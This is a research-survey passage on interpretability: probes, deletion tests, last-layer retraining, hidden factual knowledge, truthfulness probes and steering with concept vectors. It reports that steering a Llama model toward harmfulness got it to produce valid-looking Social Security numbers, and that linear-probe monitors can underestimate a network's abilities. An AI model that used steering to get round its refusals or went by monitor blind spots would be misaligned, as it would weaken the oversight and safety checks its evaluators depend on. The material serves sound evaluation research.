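Elazar and colleagues found that, across six properties, probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the damage caused by deleting the property from the representation. A probe could recover where phrases start, but deleting this information did no harm, while deleting parts of speech did a lot. When they restored the true part of speech and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss came from the missing property.

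BERT may still use phrase starts despite this result, because the deletion affected only the final hidden states and earlier layers may have already used the information. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why deleting only the direction that the probe found, a common shortcut, tests very little. Suppose a hidden state stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. After we delete that number, the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second. If later layers also read the second number, the model behaves as before, and we would wrongly conclude that it did not need y.

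Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe was as accurate as the first, and the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy on two such tasks. Deleting the whole subspace, as Elazar and colleagues did, removed 78–98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

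These large losses are less surprising than they look, because the deleted property was the answer itself and Jiang usually deleted it just before the output. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the method than about hidden computation. In one run, a new linear probe performed at chance after the deletion, but the network still solved the task, possibly because the information survived in a nonlinear form.

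Steering tests whether a model uses a direction by adding that direction instead of removing it. Steering towards the probe's answer corrected nearly two thirds of the binding errors made by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, but Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that this does not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

Jiang cites earlier work in which an intervention succeeded through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose the first number in a hidden state tracks a property but no later layer reads it, while the second affects the output but is zero on all ordinary inputs. Changing both numbers together changes the output, even though the model never uses the first. The repairs show that the later layers can respond to the right information, but finding out whether they normally rely on it also requires a deletion test.

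The function fitted by the kernel depends on the estimated direction. With 1,000 examples, a deletion test that removed the component along this direction from every new input would bring the output close to zero and raise the error from about 1.1 to 2.0. However, the kernel gives the direction no special weight in later learning.

### Behaviour: how much more training does it take?

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, provide the best evidence that a small amount of training can make a network's predictions use information already in its representation. They trained classifiers on data with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the training pictures show water birds over water or land birds over land, so a network can classify most of them by the background. They then froze the network and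 trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which the cue did not predict the class.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | All groups, before | All groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (logical relations) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
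| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The worst group is the combination of class and cue on which the classifier does worst, such as water birds over land. The networks had already learned the necessary features, but the original last layer gave them too little weight. The new last layer does slightly worse on average because the cue is useful for most of the data.

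These networks started from weights pretrained on large general datasets, so the useful features may come from that pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained image networks from scratch on pictures that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder image. The digit always matched the class during training, and the networks relied on it completely, scoring 0% on the worst group. But a new last layer did well when the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much worse when the harder image was a car or truck, unless the digit did not match the class in at least 1% of the training pictures. So the features do not depend on pretraining, but a perfect and much simpler cue can keep a network from learning harder features.

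Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify objects by texture. When texture and shape indicated different classes, a standard network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

The kind of further training matters at least as much as the amount. Kirichenko and colleagues had to supply data in which the cue failed, because more training on the original data would have done little to change the network. Similarly, Pythia-6.9B still often chose the wrong verb after phrases like "The author that admires the senators", even after completing its training run.

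For KRR, the information about u becomes useful only if a person or an algorithm such as the RFM extracts it and changes the input to the next fit.

### Hidden factual knowledge

Finished models can also encode information that their outputs don't express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states ranks answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities.

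One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, mostly variants of BMW, which has an engine with a similar name. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs. The probability that Gemma-2-9B would write the answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, the probability that it said so was higher for the correct one in five pairs. A linear probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

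Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best output-based method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the output-based scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, but they tested only three. A trained decoder of those probabilities might close part of the gap between the output-based scores and the probe. The finding that a model almost never writes some answers its probe ranks first does not depend on this comparison.

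Ye and colleagues found a similar gap in OLMo 2 for facts about entities that appear exactly once in the training text. Their internal measure reached 84%, while the models expressed only 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models.

### What truthfulness probes track

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The signal was strongest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe of Mistral-7B-Instruct at those words scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 85% of the time. A probe at the last word of the response did so 71% of the time, and the best method that used only the output did so 75% of the time.

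Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the categories where the model did not tend to give the correct answer. However, a probe trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the output probabilities alone on another kind. They conclude that models have several task-specific signals for truth, not one general signal.

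*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more positive results. It reports consistent truth directions in capable models, and probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed statements and short questions. The paper notes that the probes may partly track what people widely believe, and it does not test whether the models use these directions.

On a different reading, the probes detect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect recall, not truthfulness. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the signal depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and mostly on patterns in the answer it has just written when it doesn't. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*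 (2026) considers the model's own judgement of its answer as another confounder.

A misconception that appears throughout the training text would separate these accounts, because a probe for truth should flag it and a probe for recall should not. Orgad and colleagues' results favour recall or uncertainty. Their probes scored 0.84–0.90 at identifying questions on which a model gives many different answers, where guessing scores 0.5, but only 0.59–0.67 at identifying questions on which it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

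The accuracy of a model's judgments of its own answers should also be compared with the accuracy of judging every answer the same way. Ye and colleagues report that OLMo 2 reliably judges its answers on facts from its training data. The largest model's judgments of these answers were right 80–84% of the time, but the answers were right 80–83% of the time, so it would have done about as well by judging every answer correct. The smallest model's judgments were right only 28–34% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by judging nearly every answer wrong.

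Many probes also classify every statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such probes have no suitable output for a statement that is neither, and proposes a probe with a third option.

### Concept vectors from the AGOP

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, start with prompts that people have labelled for a concept, such as harmful or harmless; as few as 64 can be enough. At each layer of a language model, they train a recursive feature machine (RFM) to predict the label from the hidden state, and take the top eigenvectors of its AGOP as concept vectors. To detect the concept in new text, they project the hidden states onto these vectors and train a final classifier on the projections from all layers. To steer the model, they add a multiple of each layer's concept vector to the hidden states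 at that layer.

This AGOP describes the RFM, a predictor separate from the language model, so it shows which directions in the hidden state matter for predicting the label. Wang and colleagues compute the AGOP from the language model's loss, so theirs shows which directions matter for the model's predictions. Beaglehole and colleagues' vectors are therefore evidence that a concept is available, but evidence that later layers respond to them has to come from steering.

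On HaluEval, a set of true and invented answers, the detector for Llama-3.1-8B was 93.8% accurate, while GPT-4o was 65.2% accurate on the same material. The detector had learned from labelled examples in the benchmark, whereas GPT-4o had only a prompt. On FAVA, another hallucination benchmark, the two had similar accuracy, with 68.4% for the detector and 66.9% for GPT-4o.

The RFM contributed little to the HaluEval result, since a version built entirely from logistic regression reached 93.5%. It helped more when Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions learned from question answering to a more general set of responses. With a single layer, the RFM was 82% accurate there, compared with 71% for logistic regression. This suggests that the nonlinear method can find directions that depend less on the details of one dataset.

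UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* reports the team's conclusion that "the models know more than they express in responses". The detection results support this if "know" means that information about the concept is available, but they do not show that a model uses this information to generate an answer.

### Consequences for testing models

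Output tests can understate what a model encodes. In an extreme version of the Waterbirds dataset, where background and bird matched in every training picture, a network classified 38% of its worst group correctly. The same network scored 94% when the birds were shown on a plain grey background. An evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks an ability should therefore also try retraining the model's last layer, fine-tuning the model or steering it, especially if other people will be able to do the same.

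Steering can matter for safety tests. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered an instruction-tuned Llama model towards both harmfulness and Shakespearean English, it wrote out Social Security numbers that online services accepted as valid. This shows that the steered model would comply, but not that it had memorized any real person's number.

Probe results can overstate what a model will do. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they chose the most likely word at each step. Using the probe to select from 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Most of this potential improvement was not achieved because the models did not produce the correct answers that the probe would have selected.

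A probe can also miss information that a representation contains. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear readout with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe of the same hidden states got only about 20% of the answers right, so a monitor that relied on the probe would have greatly underestimated what the network could do.
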